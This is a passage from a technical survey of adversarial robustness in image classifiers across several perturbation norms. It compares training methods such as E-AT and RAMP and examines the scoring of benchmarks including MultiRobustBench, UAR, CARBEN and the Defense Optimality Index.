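| Network | Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | E-AT | 58.2 | 26.9 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 17.8 |
| ResNet-50 | RAMP | 55.6 | 25.1 | 38.3 | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| XCiT-S | E-AT | 68.4 | 38.1 | 51.8 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
| XCiT-S | RAMP | 66.0 | 35.7 | 50.2 | 30.0 | 29.1 |

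RAMP leads E-AT by 3.1 and 5.7 points in these tests. But E-AT scored 3.9 and 3.3 points lower here than in Croce and Hein's tests, and RAMP's 20.9% on the ResNet-50 is below the 21.7% that Croce and Hein originally reported for E-AT. The full AutoAttack is slightly stronger than the two APGD attacks, but the difference is rarely several points on adversarially trained networks.

Training settings are a more likely cause. Jiang and Singh used smaller batches and lower learning rates than Croce and Hein (0.005 rather than 0.01 for the ResNet-50, and 0.0001 rather than 0.0005 for the XCiT-S). A network changes less in one epoch at a lower learning rate. The XCiT-S results fit this explanation, since E-AT kept more of the network's original ℓ∞ accuracy in Jiang and Singh's version (38.1% against 36.4%) and gained less under ℓ1 (23.8% against 28.4%). So RAMP's 29.1% on the XCiT-S is the best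 figure at these budgets in either paper, but its lead over a well-tuned E-AT is probably closer to 2 points than to 6.

On CIFAR-10, RAMP improved the WideResNet-70-16 by increasing the overlap between the examples it classified correctly under each norm. On ImageNet, RAMP raised the XCiT-S's accuracy under ℓ1, its weakest norm, by 6.2 points, but lowered its clean accuracy by about 2 points and its ℓ∞ accuracy by 2.

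### Why ℓ1 is weakest on ImageNet and ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10

In the standard CIFAR-10 tests, nearly every multi-norm model has its lowest accuracy under ℓ∞. On ImageNet, all the fine-tuned networks have it under ℓ1. Networks trained on one norm alone show the same reversal, which suggests that the budgets are responsible and not the multi-norm training. These are Croce and Hein's figures for specialists, each tested under its own norm:

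| Dataset and network | ℓ∞ specialist (%) | ℓ1 specialist (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 52.0 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 29.8 | 28.7 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 35.6 | 30.1 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 41.7 | 33.9 |

The ℓ∞ budget is 4/255 on ImageNet, half the CIFAR-10 budget. When Jiang and Singh reduced the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget to 4/255 and kept the other budgets the same, accuracy was lowest under ℓ1, as it is on ImageNet. Tramèr and Boneh's models trained against a single norm, tested at 4/255 with a smaller ℓ1 budget, also did worse under ℓ1 (66.2%) than under ℓ∞ (71.0%). Halving the ℓ∞ budget is therefore enough to reverse the order of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ accuracy, even on the same images.

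The short training may add to the effect, since most of the ImageNet networks started with almost no ℓ1 accuracy and had only one epoch to gain it. The ImageNet ℓ1 specialists in the table also had only one epoch of ℓ1 training, so an ℓ1 specialist trained from scratch might do better.

In Patil and colleagues' ImageNet tests, no norm clearly had the lowest accuracy. SNAP's ResNet-50 had 37.4% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks and 37.8% under ℓ2 attacks. Compared with Croce and Hein's budgets, theirs make ℓ2 attacks much harder to resist relative to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. A linear classifier that resists their ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets is guaranteed to resist ℓ2 changes of only up to 0.75, but they tested changes of up to 2. With Croce and Hein's budgets, the guarantee reaches 2.

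### How far one model trails the specialists

If the norms did not conflict, a single network could match each specialist under its own norm, and its union accuracy could be as high as the lower of the specialists' scores. The table compares this target with the best union accuracy measured on the same type of network in the same paper. It omits ℓ2 specialists because they always score higher than at least one of the others.

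| Test | Lower specialist score (%) | Best union (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet, smaller budgets, Tramèr and Boneh | 66.2 | 61.1 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Croce and Hein | 48.1 | 44.0 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, Croce and Hein | 52.0 | 47.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, Croce and Hein | 65.6 | 51.2 | 14.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, Croce and Hein | 28.7 | 23.1 | 5.6 |
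| ImageNet, XCiT-S, Croce and Hein | 33.9 | 26.7 | 7.2 |

The gap is 4 to 7 points in five of the six tests and 14 points in the sixth, which uses a WideResNet-70-16. That comparison is the least fair, because the ℓ∞ specialist had a full training run with extra data and the multi-norm version had only three further epochs. These papers include no network of that size trained from scratch on several norms, so it is unclear how much of that gap a longer run would close.

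In the toy problem of Tramèr and Boneh, with one strong feature and many weak ones, the conflict is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise. The d weak features follow

$$x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

where α is a positive constant. The theorem that no classifier has an average error below one half holds for an ℓ∞ budget of 2η and an ℓ1 budget of 2.

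The conflict appears in a numerical example with d = 3,072, the input size of CIFAR-10, and α = 2, so that η is about 0.036. Each weak feature has the right sign only 51.4% of the time, but their sum has the right sign 97.7% of the time. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 lowers the accuracy of a classifier that uses this sum only to 97.5%. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.072, which is tiny next to the noise but lowers accuracy to 2.3%. With p₀ = 0.95, a classifier that uses the strong feature keeps 95% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack but has 0% under the ℓ1 attack. Averaged over the two attacks, accuracy is 49.9% for the first classifier and 47.5% for the second.

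No cleverer classifier can do better, and the reason is short. Let the ℓ∞ attacker shift every weak feature by 2η away from the true class, and let the ℓ1 attacker flip the sign of the strong feature, which uses its budget of 2 exactly. Now compare two groups of inputs:

| Inputs | Strong feature is +1 with probability | Weak features centre on |
|---|---|---|
| True class +1, after the ℓ∞ attack | p₀ | −η |
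| True class −1, after the ℓ1 attack | p₀ | −η |

The two groups have exactly the same distribution, so a classifier must answer +1 equally often on both. If it answers +1 on 80% of each group, its error rate is 20% on the first and 80% on the second. The two error rates always add up to 1. The same holds for class −1 after the ℓ∞ attack and class +1 after the ℓ1 attack. The error averaged over both classes and both attacks is therefore one half, and a better attack can only raise it.

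The proof does not set a limit for real images. It relies on attacks that erase the difference between the classes, so that even a perfect observer could not tell which class an attacked input came from. Researchers choose perturbation budgets for images so that a person can still recognize the object, and in those cases a classifier that resists every allowed change is possible in principle. Tramèr and Boneh say that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data and need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable.

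The result also depends on the budgets. If the ℓ1 budget were below 1, the strong feature would keep its sign, and a classifier using it would have accuracy p₀ under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh describe other settings in which a classifier can resist both attacks only if it is nonlinear. The theorem therefore shows that robustness to ℓ1 and robustness to ℓ∞ can conflict, but experiments are needed to determine whether they do on photographs.

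Tramèr and Boneh's MAX and AVG models reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the networks were large enough to fit their training data, and their errors came on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorized more because they could not find features that resist both attacks. The experiments do not settle whether such features are hard to learn or do not exist. If they are hard to learn, more data should help, and the higher scores of the networks with extra data fit that view. But extra data also helps ℓ∞ specialists, so those scores do not show that the gap between a specialist and a multi-norm model shrinks.

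### Results from 2025 and 2026

None of the recent results can be compared directly with the 53.3% and 29.1%. *S²O* (2026) adds a penalty on correlations between a network's weights and can be combined with other forms of adversarial training. Its multi-norm test on CIFAR-10 uses an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the standard 8/255, so its scores are much higher than they would be at the standard budget. RAMP had 59.1% union accuracy on a ResNet-18 at S²O's budgets, compared with 44.6% at the standard ones. *Generalist++* (2025) reports an average over ℓ∞ and ℓ2 as its "union" result.

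*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, August 2026) reports results on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An attacker has fewer wrong classes to aim for in ImageNet-100, so accuracy there is weak evidence of accuracy on full ImageNet. The method's 2.37-point lead on CIFAR-100 is over other methods on that dataset and should not be added to the CIFAR-10 record.

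The average fall of 23.5 points that *Auto-ART* (April 2026) reports between ℓ∞ and worst-case accuracy on RobustBench models is hard to interpret, because its abstract describes the same number as the gap between average and worst-case robustness. Croce and Hein's figures suggest a much larger fall for ℓ∞-trained models. They tested five such CIFAR-10 networks before fine-tuning them:

| ℓ∞-trained network | ℓ∞ (%) | Union (%) | Fall (points) |
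|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Engstrom and colleagues | 50.9 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| WideResNet-34-20, Gowal and colleagues | 56.6 | 8.5 | 48.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10, Carmon and colleagues | 59.1 | 8.0 | 51.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10, Gowal and colleagues | 62.9 | 10.8 | 52.1 |
| WideResNet-70-16, Gowal and colleagues | 65.6 | 8.1 | 57.5 |

The average drop is 50.9 points, more than twice Auto-ART's 23.5. In this small group, networks that were more robust under ℓ∞ lost more. Weaker ℓ1 attacks, a smaller ℓ1 budget or a different mix of models would shrink the drop. For three networks trained on ℓ2 attacks, union accuracy was only 7 to 11 points below ℓ∞ accuracy, because their ℓ∞ accuracy was already low. Auto-ART's figure is better read as a sign that single-norm scores overstate robustness than as an estimate of how much a particular model will lose.

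### The comparable figures

The last table contains only union accuracies at the standard budgets, for networks that Croce and Hein, and also Jiang and Singh, fine-tuned from the same starting point. The budgets for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 are 8/255, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255, 2 and 255 on ImageNet. The 2022 column comes from the two APGD attacks, on 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. The two 2024 columns come from AutoAttack on every test image, so they allow the closest comparison between methods.

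| Dataset | Network | Extra data | E-AT, 2022 | E-AT, 2024 repeat | RAMP, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | no | 43.4 | 41.6 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-20 | no | 46.2 | 45.1 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, Carmon and colleagues | yes | 48.7 | 47.9 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, Gowal and colleagues | yes | 50.1 | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | yes | 51.2 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
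| ImageNet | ResNet-50, Engstrom and colleagues | no | 21.7 | 17.8 | 20.9 |
| ImageNet | XCiT-S | no | 26.7 | 23.4 | 29.1 |

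## How does MultiRobustBench score models against nine kinds of attack?

The union scores in the previous section cover at most three norms, with one budget for each. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tests 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all, and puts the results on a public leaderboard. It replaces union accuracy with the competitiveness ratio (CR), which accounts for how hard each attack is to resist. The CR divides a model's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of a reference network trained on that attack.

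### The attacks

Three of the nine types are the usual norms. The other six change an image in ways that norm balls describe badly.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Largest strength |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | pixel values, with a limit on the total change | 30 |
| ℓ2 | pixel values, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change | 2.5 |
| ℓ∞ | pixel values, with a limit on each single change | 0.1 |
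| StAdv | the positions of pixels, with neighbours moving together | 0.1 |
| Elastic | the positions of pixels, along a smoothed displacement field | 1 |
| ReColor | colours, through a function that maps each colour to a nearby one | 0.1 |
| ℓ1 JPEG | the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression stores, with an ℓ1 limit | 20 |
| ℓ∞ JPEG | the same coefficients, with an ℓ∞ limit | 0.2 |
| LPIPS | anything, provided a trained network's internal responses to the image stay similar | 0.5 |

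The strengths rise in 20 equal steps, so the ℓ1 attacks use budgets of 1.5, 3, 4.5 and so on up to 30. The largest ℓ2 budget is five times the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, and the largest ℓ∞ budget is 25.5/255, more than three times the standard 8/255. Only 8 of the 20 ℓ1 strengths, 4 of the ℓ2 strengths and 6 of the ℓ∞ strengths are within the standard budgets.

To save computation, Dai and colleagues used a binary search instead of running all 180 attacks on every image. The search finds the smallest strength at which each type of attack makes the model misclassify each image, and takes about five runs per type instead of 20. The results give the model's accuracy at every strength. This method assumes that an attack that succeeds on an image at one strength would also succeed at every higher strength, which is true of a perfect attack but not always of a real one.

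Six of the 16 models were trained on attacks from a single norm, and five on attacks from ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together (two from Madaan and colleagues, and one each for AVG, MAX and MSD). Another was trained on LPIPS attacks, which is known as perceptual adversarial training. Three more were trained with variation regularization, which penalizes differences between the network's outputs for two attacked versions of an image. The last, by Jin and Rinard, was trained on images with random changes and no attacks.

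### A game between learner and attacker

Dai and colleagues describe the test as a game. The environment fixes a set K of attacks that can occur at test time, a smaller or equal set that the learner knows about, and a threshold γ. The learner trains a model h using only the known attacks, and wins if

$$\frac{\mathrm{err}(h;K)}{\min_{h^*}\mathrm{err}(h^*;K)} \le \gamma$$

where the minimum runs over all the models the learner could have chosen. If the best possible model makes errors on 40% of images and γ is 1.25, the learner wins with an error rate of up to 50%.

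The learner may know all, some or none of the attacks in K. In the usual tests of MAX or MSD, it knows all of them. A learner that knows none might have prepared for faint noise and then face a visible sticker on the image. Partial knowledge is the most realistic case for a deployed classifier, since attackers can use the known attacks and also invent new ones.

No model on the leaderboard has full knowledge of the test attacks. One column gives the share of them that each model saw in training, out of a total of 181 that counts unmodified images as an attack. A model trained on ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 has seen four attack strengths and the unmodified images, or 5 of 181 (2.76%). The models by Madaan and colleagues are listed at 8.84% (16 of 181), based on an ℓ1 training budget of 2000/255. Croce and Hein found that the method's published test score, which was labeled with the same budget,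 actually used a budget of 12. If training also used 12, the share would be 10.5%.

### The competitiveness ratio

Write acc(h, P) for the accuracy of model h under attack P, and acc\*(P) for the best accuracy that any model could reach under P. The leaderboard has two versions of CR:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{100}{|K|}\sum_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}, \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

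Nobody knows acc\*(P), so Dai and colleagues estimate it. They train three ResNet-18 networks on the attack in question and average their accuracies.

Suppose the reference networks reach 80%, 50% and 20% accuracy against three attacks. The accuracies of the two models below are invented.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Average CR | Worst-case CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy (%) | 80 | 50 | 20 | | |
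| Model X, accuracy (%) | 72 | 40 | 10 | | |
| Model X, ratio | 90 | 80 | 50 | 73.3 | 50 |
| Model Y, accuracy (%) | 32 | 30 | 16 | | |
| Model Y, ratio | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60.0 | 40 |

Model X wins on both scores, but its lowest accuracy is 10%, against 16% for model Y. Union accuracy can therefore be at most 10% for X and 16% for Y. The worst ratio and the lowest accuracy rank the models differently because Y's worst ratio comes from attack A, the easiest of the three. An attacker would choose C over A against Y, because C breaks 84% of the images and A only 68%.

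### The stability constant

The leaderboard also reports a stability constant, which is meant to show whether a model's accuracy collapses when it meets an attack about as hard as those it trained on. The difficulty s(P) of an attack is the error rate of the reference networks under it. The constant is

$$L = \max_{P_1,\,P_2}\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}$$

where P₁ is an attack the learner knows, P₂ is any attack in K, and their difficulties differ by no more than 3 percentage points. If a model has 70% accuracy under a familiar ℓ2 attack and 10% under a spatial attack that is 1 point harder, the ratio for that pair is 60. A lower constant is better.

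The constant is fragile in practice. The leading model by average CR has a constant of 1,901. Accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, so if accuracy and difficulty are in the same unit, a constant that large requires two attacks whose difficulties differ by at most about 0.05 points. Retraining the reference networks could easily change a difference that small.

The constant also depends on what the model trained on. Jin and Rinard's model has by far the lowest value on the leaderboard's top lists, 1.75, because it trained only on unmodified images and few attacks are as easy for it as an unmodified image. Dai and colleagues found that narrowing the 3-point window to 1 point reduced this model's constant to 0. The MultiRobustBench site advises comparing constants only between models with the same training threat model. Within such groups, variation regularization lowers the constant,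 for example from 5,823 to 4,947 for models trained on LPIPS attacks.

### Results

The table gives the top three models on each leaderboard. WRN-28-10 is short for WideResNet-28-10.

| Leaderboard | Model | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Madaan and colleagues, three norms, extra data | WRN-28-10 | 88.87 | 67.76 |
| Average | Rebuffi and colleagues, ℓ2 only, synthetic data | WRN-28-10 | 91.79 | 65.44 |
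| Average | Madaan and colleagues, three norms | WRN-28-10 | 81.45 | 63.54 |
| Worst case | LPIPS training with variation regularization | ResNet-50 | 72.47 | 3.30 |
| Worst case | LPIPS training | ResNet-50 | 71.58 | 3.04 |
| Worst case | Jin and Rinard, no attacks in training | ResNet-18 | 72.14 | 2.47 |

A model trained on ℓ2 attacks alone has the second-best average, only 2.3 points behind a model trained on all three norms and ahead of a third model that used the same three-norm method. Training on more norms therefore doesn't guarantee a better average over attacks that mostly lie outside those norms. However, the top two models used additional training images and the third did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training norms.

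The worst-case scores are all very low. Since acc\*(P) can't exceed 100%, a worst-case CR of 3.30 means some attack leaves the model with at most 3.3% accuracy. Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so Dai and colleagues conclude that every model does worse than that in the worst case.

A program that answered "cat" to every image would keep 10% accuracy under every attack. Its lowest ratio would come from the unmodified images, where an ordinary ResNet-18 gets about 94%, so its worst-case CR would be about 10.6, three times the leader's score. The worst-case ranking therefore compares models whose scores are all too low to matter.

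Compared with a network trained on the same attack, these models do worst against attacks that move pixels. Dai and colleagues computed the average CR for each type of attack separately, and the best score any model achieved was 38.48 for elastic attacks and 50.35 for StAdv. None of the top three models by overall average achieved either of these scores. None of the 16 models had trained on elastic or StAdv attacks.

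The 2023 paper expressed hope of adding other datasets, though the computation required was an obstacle to including ImageNet. At the end of 2025, the site still described the same nine attacks at 20 strengths, on CIFAR-10 only.

### Network size, training length and extra data

The leaderboard models differ in many ways, so Dai and colleagues trained their own networks to separate the effects of those differences. The scores from these tests are not comparable with the leaderboard's because the tests used weaker ℓp attacks.

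Smaller networks generally scored higher. Among ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, the two smallest had the best CR, whether the training attacks were LPIPS, ℓ∞, ℓ2 or the three norms together. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attacks they train on. The comparison varied only depth, within one family of networks and one training recipe. Size seems to help against known attacks, as it did for Croce and Hein's MAX model. Even against the unseen attacks StAdv and ReColor, larger networks trained on LPIPS did better in the worst case.

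Longer training raised the average CR and lowered the worst-case CR. An untrained network is close to guessing, so it keeps about 10% accuracy even under the worst attack, but it loses that accuracy as it trains. With ℓ∞ attacks, nearly all of the fall in worst-case CR came within the first 50 epochs. For networks trained on LPIPS, the fall was due to elastic attacks, because the worst-case score for every other attack type tended to improve with training. Surprisingly, adding elastic attacks to the training did not change this pattern much, and Dai and colleagues don't explain why.

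Adding a million synthetic images to the training set improved the average CR. With them, a ResNet-18 trained on LPIPS attacks reached 69.14, which MultiRobustBench calls the best score so far, though its warning about the weaker attacks applies here too. In the worst case, the extra images made no clear difference with LPIPS or ℓ∞ training, hurt with ℓ2 training, and helped only when the network trained on all three norms. They also made LPIPS-trained networks noticeably worse against StAdv and ReColor. More images of the same kind seem to strengthen a model against attacks that resemble its training attacks and do little against the rest.

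### Worst-case CR is not a union

The worst-case CR is the lowest of 181 ratios, each measured on the whole test set, so it doesn't show how many images a model classifies correctly under all 180 attacks. That per-image union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack. For the leading model it would be at most 3.3%, and probably less, because different attacks cause errors on different images.

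Most of the 180 attacks would have no effect on that union. Each type's strongest version allows every change that its weaker versions allow, so with perfect attacks an image survives all 180 exactly when it survives the nine strongest. The union would then test models at an ℓ1 budget of 30, an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 and so on, and every model would score close to zero. But the binary search records the budget at which each image fails under each type, so the same data would also give the union at smaller budgets without any new attacks.

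The choice of the largest strength affects CR too. Suppose a type of attack has four strengths, with these invented accuracies:

| Strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy (%) | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Model accuracy (%) | 88 | 60 | 20 | 1 |
| Ratio | 97.8 | 75.0 | 28.6 | 1.7 |

The average CR is 50.8 and the worst-case CR is 1.7. Without the strongest attack, the same model and references would give 67.1 and 28.6. The site's graphs of accuracy against strength for each attack better show how a model behaves at the usual budgets.

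### The reference networks and the attacks

Every CR depends on reference accuracies from ResNet-18 networks, which were chosen because they are quick to train. A larger network, or one trained on extra data, can exceed the reference accuracy and score above 100 on an attack. Dai and colleagues count this as an advantage because the score then reflects improvements in architecture. But a defence can also gain points by using a bigger network, and the top three models on the average leaderboard are all WideResNets.

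Dai and colleagues kept the version of each reference network that did best on the test set, which makes the references slightly too high and every CR slightly too low. Some references may instead be too low, because training on an attack at exactly the test strength does not always give the best accuracy at that strength.

For the ℓp norms, the benchmark uses only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, the targeted versions of APGD and FAB. It leaves out Square Attack, the only one of the four that doesn't need gradients. The rules exclude randomized models and models with zero gradients, but a network can pass those checks and still mask its gradients. A network like the one by Xiao and colleagues, which resisted FAB but not Square Attack, could therefore rank too high.

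### An earlier score: UAR and mUAR

Dividing by the accuracy of a specially trained network was not a new idea. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, had done so in order to test models on attacks they had not trained on. They call the reference accuracy ATA, for adversarial training accuracy. For an attack A at six strengths, the unforeseen attack robustness is

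$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{acc}(h,A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

and the mean, mUAR, averages this over six attacks: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, and simulated fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture).

UAR divides the sum of a model's accuracies by the sum of the reference accuracies, whereas CR averages the separate ratios. If the references are 80% and 20% and a model has 72% and 4%, UAR is 76 and the average of the ratios is 55. A weak result under a strong attack lowers CR much more than UAR. Dai and colleagues note that UAR is a special case of one of their alternative versions of CR. They also object that mUAR weights each type of attack equally and so can still favour models that do well on easy types. This objection is hard to follow, because the average CR also weights each type equally, with 20 attacks per type.

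Kang and colleagues chose attack strengths more carefully. They set the smallest strength where a network trained on the attack does about as well against it as an ordinary network does on clean images, and the largest where accuracy falls below 25% or people can no longer recognize the images. From that range they picked the six strengths whose reference accuracies best match those for ℓ∞. They also let the reference network train at a different strength from the test strength, because this sometimes gives higher accuracy.

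They tested ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100. The table gives some of their results, with training budgets on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

| Training attacks | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR for ℓ∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255, and ℓ2, 18.8 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

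Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered mUAR by almost 5, a drop that testing with only ℓ∞ attacks would not have revealed. Among models trained on a single norm, training on ℓ2 attacks gave the best mUAR. Adding ℓ∞ attacks raised it by only 0.2 points and doubled the computation. This is consistent with the strong ℓ2-trained model on MultiRobustBench, which uses a different dataset and a partly different set of attacks.

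### Should a score allow for hard attacks?

Dai and colleagues begin their case against union accuracy with an extreme example. Suppose one attack in the set is so hard that even the best possible model can only guess. On CIFAR-10, every model's union accuracy is then at most 10%, which hides any progress against the other attacks. Dividing by the reference accuracy avoids this problem, because a model that does as well as possible under the hard attack scores 100 on it.

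The security reply is that the attacker chooses the attack, so a model that fails under one attack is vulnerable to anyone who can run it, even if every other model fails too. On this view, a union accuracy near zero correctly reflects how vulnerable the model is. If the attack is impossible to resist because it changes what the picture shows, then the budget is too high and should be lowered.

The choice can affect the order of models on the leaderboard. Dai and colleagues also tried a version of the worst-case score that divides a model's lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy. That divisor is the same for all models, so this version ranks them purely by lowest accuracy. It had the same top three as the worst-case CR but in reverse order, with Jin and Rinard's model first and the winner by worst-case CR third.

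Dividing by a reference also creates a problem with strong attacks. If the reference network reaches only 15% against some attack, the program that always answers "cat" gets a ratio of 67 on it. A single attack can still dominate the worst-case score, and Dai and colleagues say in their conference slides that spatial attacks generally do. Dividing changes which attack decides the ranking, from the one with the lowest accuracy to the one where models trail the specialists most.

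The union score, measured at attack budgets that don't change an input's true label, is therefore better for claims about security. CR is more useful for finding neglected attacks, because a low ratio means that training on the attack would help and that nobody has yet found another way to get the same benefit.

Both research groups have since published tests without the division. In the 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced mUAR with UA2, the plain average of a model's accuracies under eight attacks. They chose one medium strength for each attack and had human volunteers check that the images kept their meaning. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained on ℓ∞ attacks had 38.9% accuracy under ℓ∞ and a UA2 of 10.0%. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a much larger network with no robustness training, had 0.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ and a UA2 of 19.2%.

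*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) reports union and average accuracy for models exposed to new attacks one after another. Its results support both sides of the dispute. Over 12 attacks, a CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ2 had an average accuracy of 44.25% and a union accuracy of 0.10%, while one trained on ℓ∞ had 48.66% and 1.31%. The ℓ2 model's accuracy was 0.79% under StAdv alone, so a single attack accounted for nearly all of its loss in union accuracy, which is consistent with the objection to the union.

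With four attacks, the union was more informative because it ranked two methods differently from the average. MAX, trained from scratch on ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor attacks, had the higher union accuracy, 37.44% to 34.92%. The new method, which adds the attacks one at a time and penalizes large shifts in the network's outputs, had the higher average, 58.85% to 54.18%, and took less than half the training time. MAX is more accurate if the attacker can choose the most effective attack for each input, and the new method is more accurate if the attack is picked at random.

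### Several changes to one image

In all of these tests the attacker makes one kind of change to each image. *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) provides a leaderboard for robustness to attacks that combine several kinds. Its composite attack changes an image's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotates it, and adds ℓ∞ noise. PGD optimizes each change, and the attack also searches for the most damaging order. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) introduced the attack and generalized adversarial training, which uses it to train models.

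A composite attacker is stronger than one limited to a union of the same six changes. Any step can leave the image as it is, so the composite attacker can always fall back on a single change. With perfect attacks and the same strengths, accuracy under composite attacks is therefore never higher than union accuracy. The top three CIFAR-10 models at the time of the paper show how much lower than an ℓ∞ score it can be:

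| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ (%) | Five changes without ℓ∞ (%) | All six changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized adversarial training, WRN-34-10 | 85.37 | 41.92 | 70.33 | 21.70 |
| ℓ∞ training with generated data, WRN-34-20 | 85.64 | 56.85 | 22.21 | 6.56 |
| ℓ∞ training with generated data, WRN-70-16 | 88.74 | 66.10 | 17.37 | 4.88 |

The order under AutoAttack is the reverse of the order under all six changes. The winner had an advantage because it was the only one of the three models trained on the test attacks. Hsiung and colleagues also compared the rankings of the ten best ℓ∞ models on RobustBench under AutoAttack and the composite attack. The rank correlation was 0.38, and 0.16 when the composite attack left out ℓ∞ noise. Correlations that low are hard to tell from zero with only ten models, and the ten had similar ℓ∞ scores.

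Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues argue that CARBEN is not very informative about robustness to several attacks, because changing the hue or brightness of a whole image uniformly is a much weaker attack than StAdv or ReColor, which can change pixels differently. CARBEN also tests each change at only one strength. MultiRobustBench tests stronger attacks at many strengths, but only one attack at a time, and neither leaderboard tests combinations of the stronger attacks.

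### A score without trained references

The Defense Optimality Index, which Scionis and colleagues published in July 2026, compares a model with other models instead of specially trained networks. For each image, they find the smallest change that breaks each model in a pool, and keep the largest of these distances as the benchmark for that image. The index is the area under a model's curve of accuracy against budget, divided by the area under the benchmark's curve. The area under such a curve equals the average distance over all images, so the index is simply

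$$\mathrm{DOI} = 100\times\frac{\text{average distance needed to break the model}}{\text{average of the benchmark distances}}$$

This avoids both the reference networks and the need to choose a maximum attack strength. But the score depends on the pool, since adding a more robust model lowers the other models' scores, so Scionis and colleagues fix the pool and publish it.

They compute the index separately for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and don't combine the four scores. Among 20 CIFAR-10 models, the MSD model by Maini and colleagues ranks second under ℓ0, third under ℓ1, seventh under ℓ2 and 15th under ℓ∞. The best model under ℓ∞, from Gowal and colleagues, is 14th under ℓ1. The results do support Dai and colleagues' use of many attack strengths, because 17 of the same 20 models moved by at least five places when ranked with AutoAttack at a range of ℓ2 budgets.

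## What can still break a model that scores well on a union?

A model with high union accuracy has withstood a fixed list of attacks, each using one kind of change per image. An attacker can mix two kinds of change in the same image or use a kind that the test left out. Even for the tested kinds of change, failed attacks do not prove that no adversarial example exists.

### Mixing two kinds of change

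Tramèr and Boneh study what they call an affine attacker, who splits the effort between two threat models. For each image, this attacker chooses a share β between 0 and 1, spends β of the first budget on one kind of change and 1 − β of the second budget on the other, and adds the two changes together:

$$S_{\text{affine}} = \{\, r_1 + r_2 \;:\; r_1 \in \beta S_1,\; r_2 \in (1-\beta) S_2,\; 0 \le \beta \le 1 \,\}$$

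When β is 0 or 1, the attack uses only one kind of change, so the affine attacker can do everything the union attacker can.

The mixtures include images that the union excludes. With budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 7.84 for ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, an attacker who splits them evenly can change every value by 2/255 and also change a few values by a total of 3.92. The combined perturbation has an ℓ1 norm of up to 28, more than three times the ℓ1 budget, and its largest single change is far above the ℓ∞ budget.

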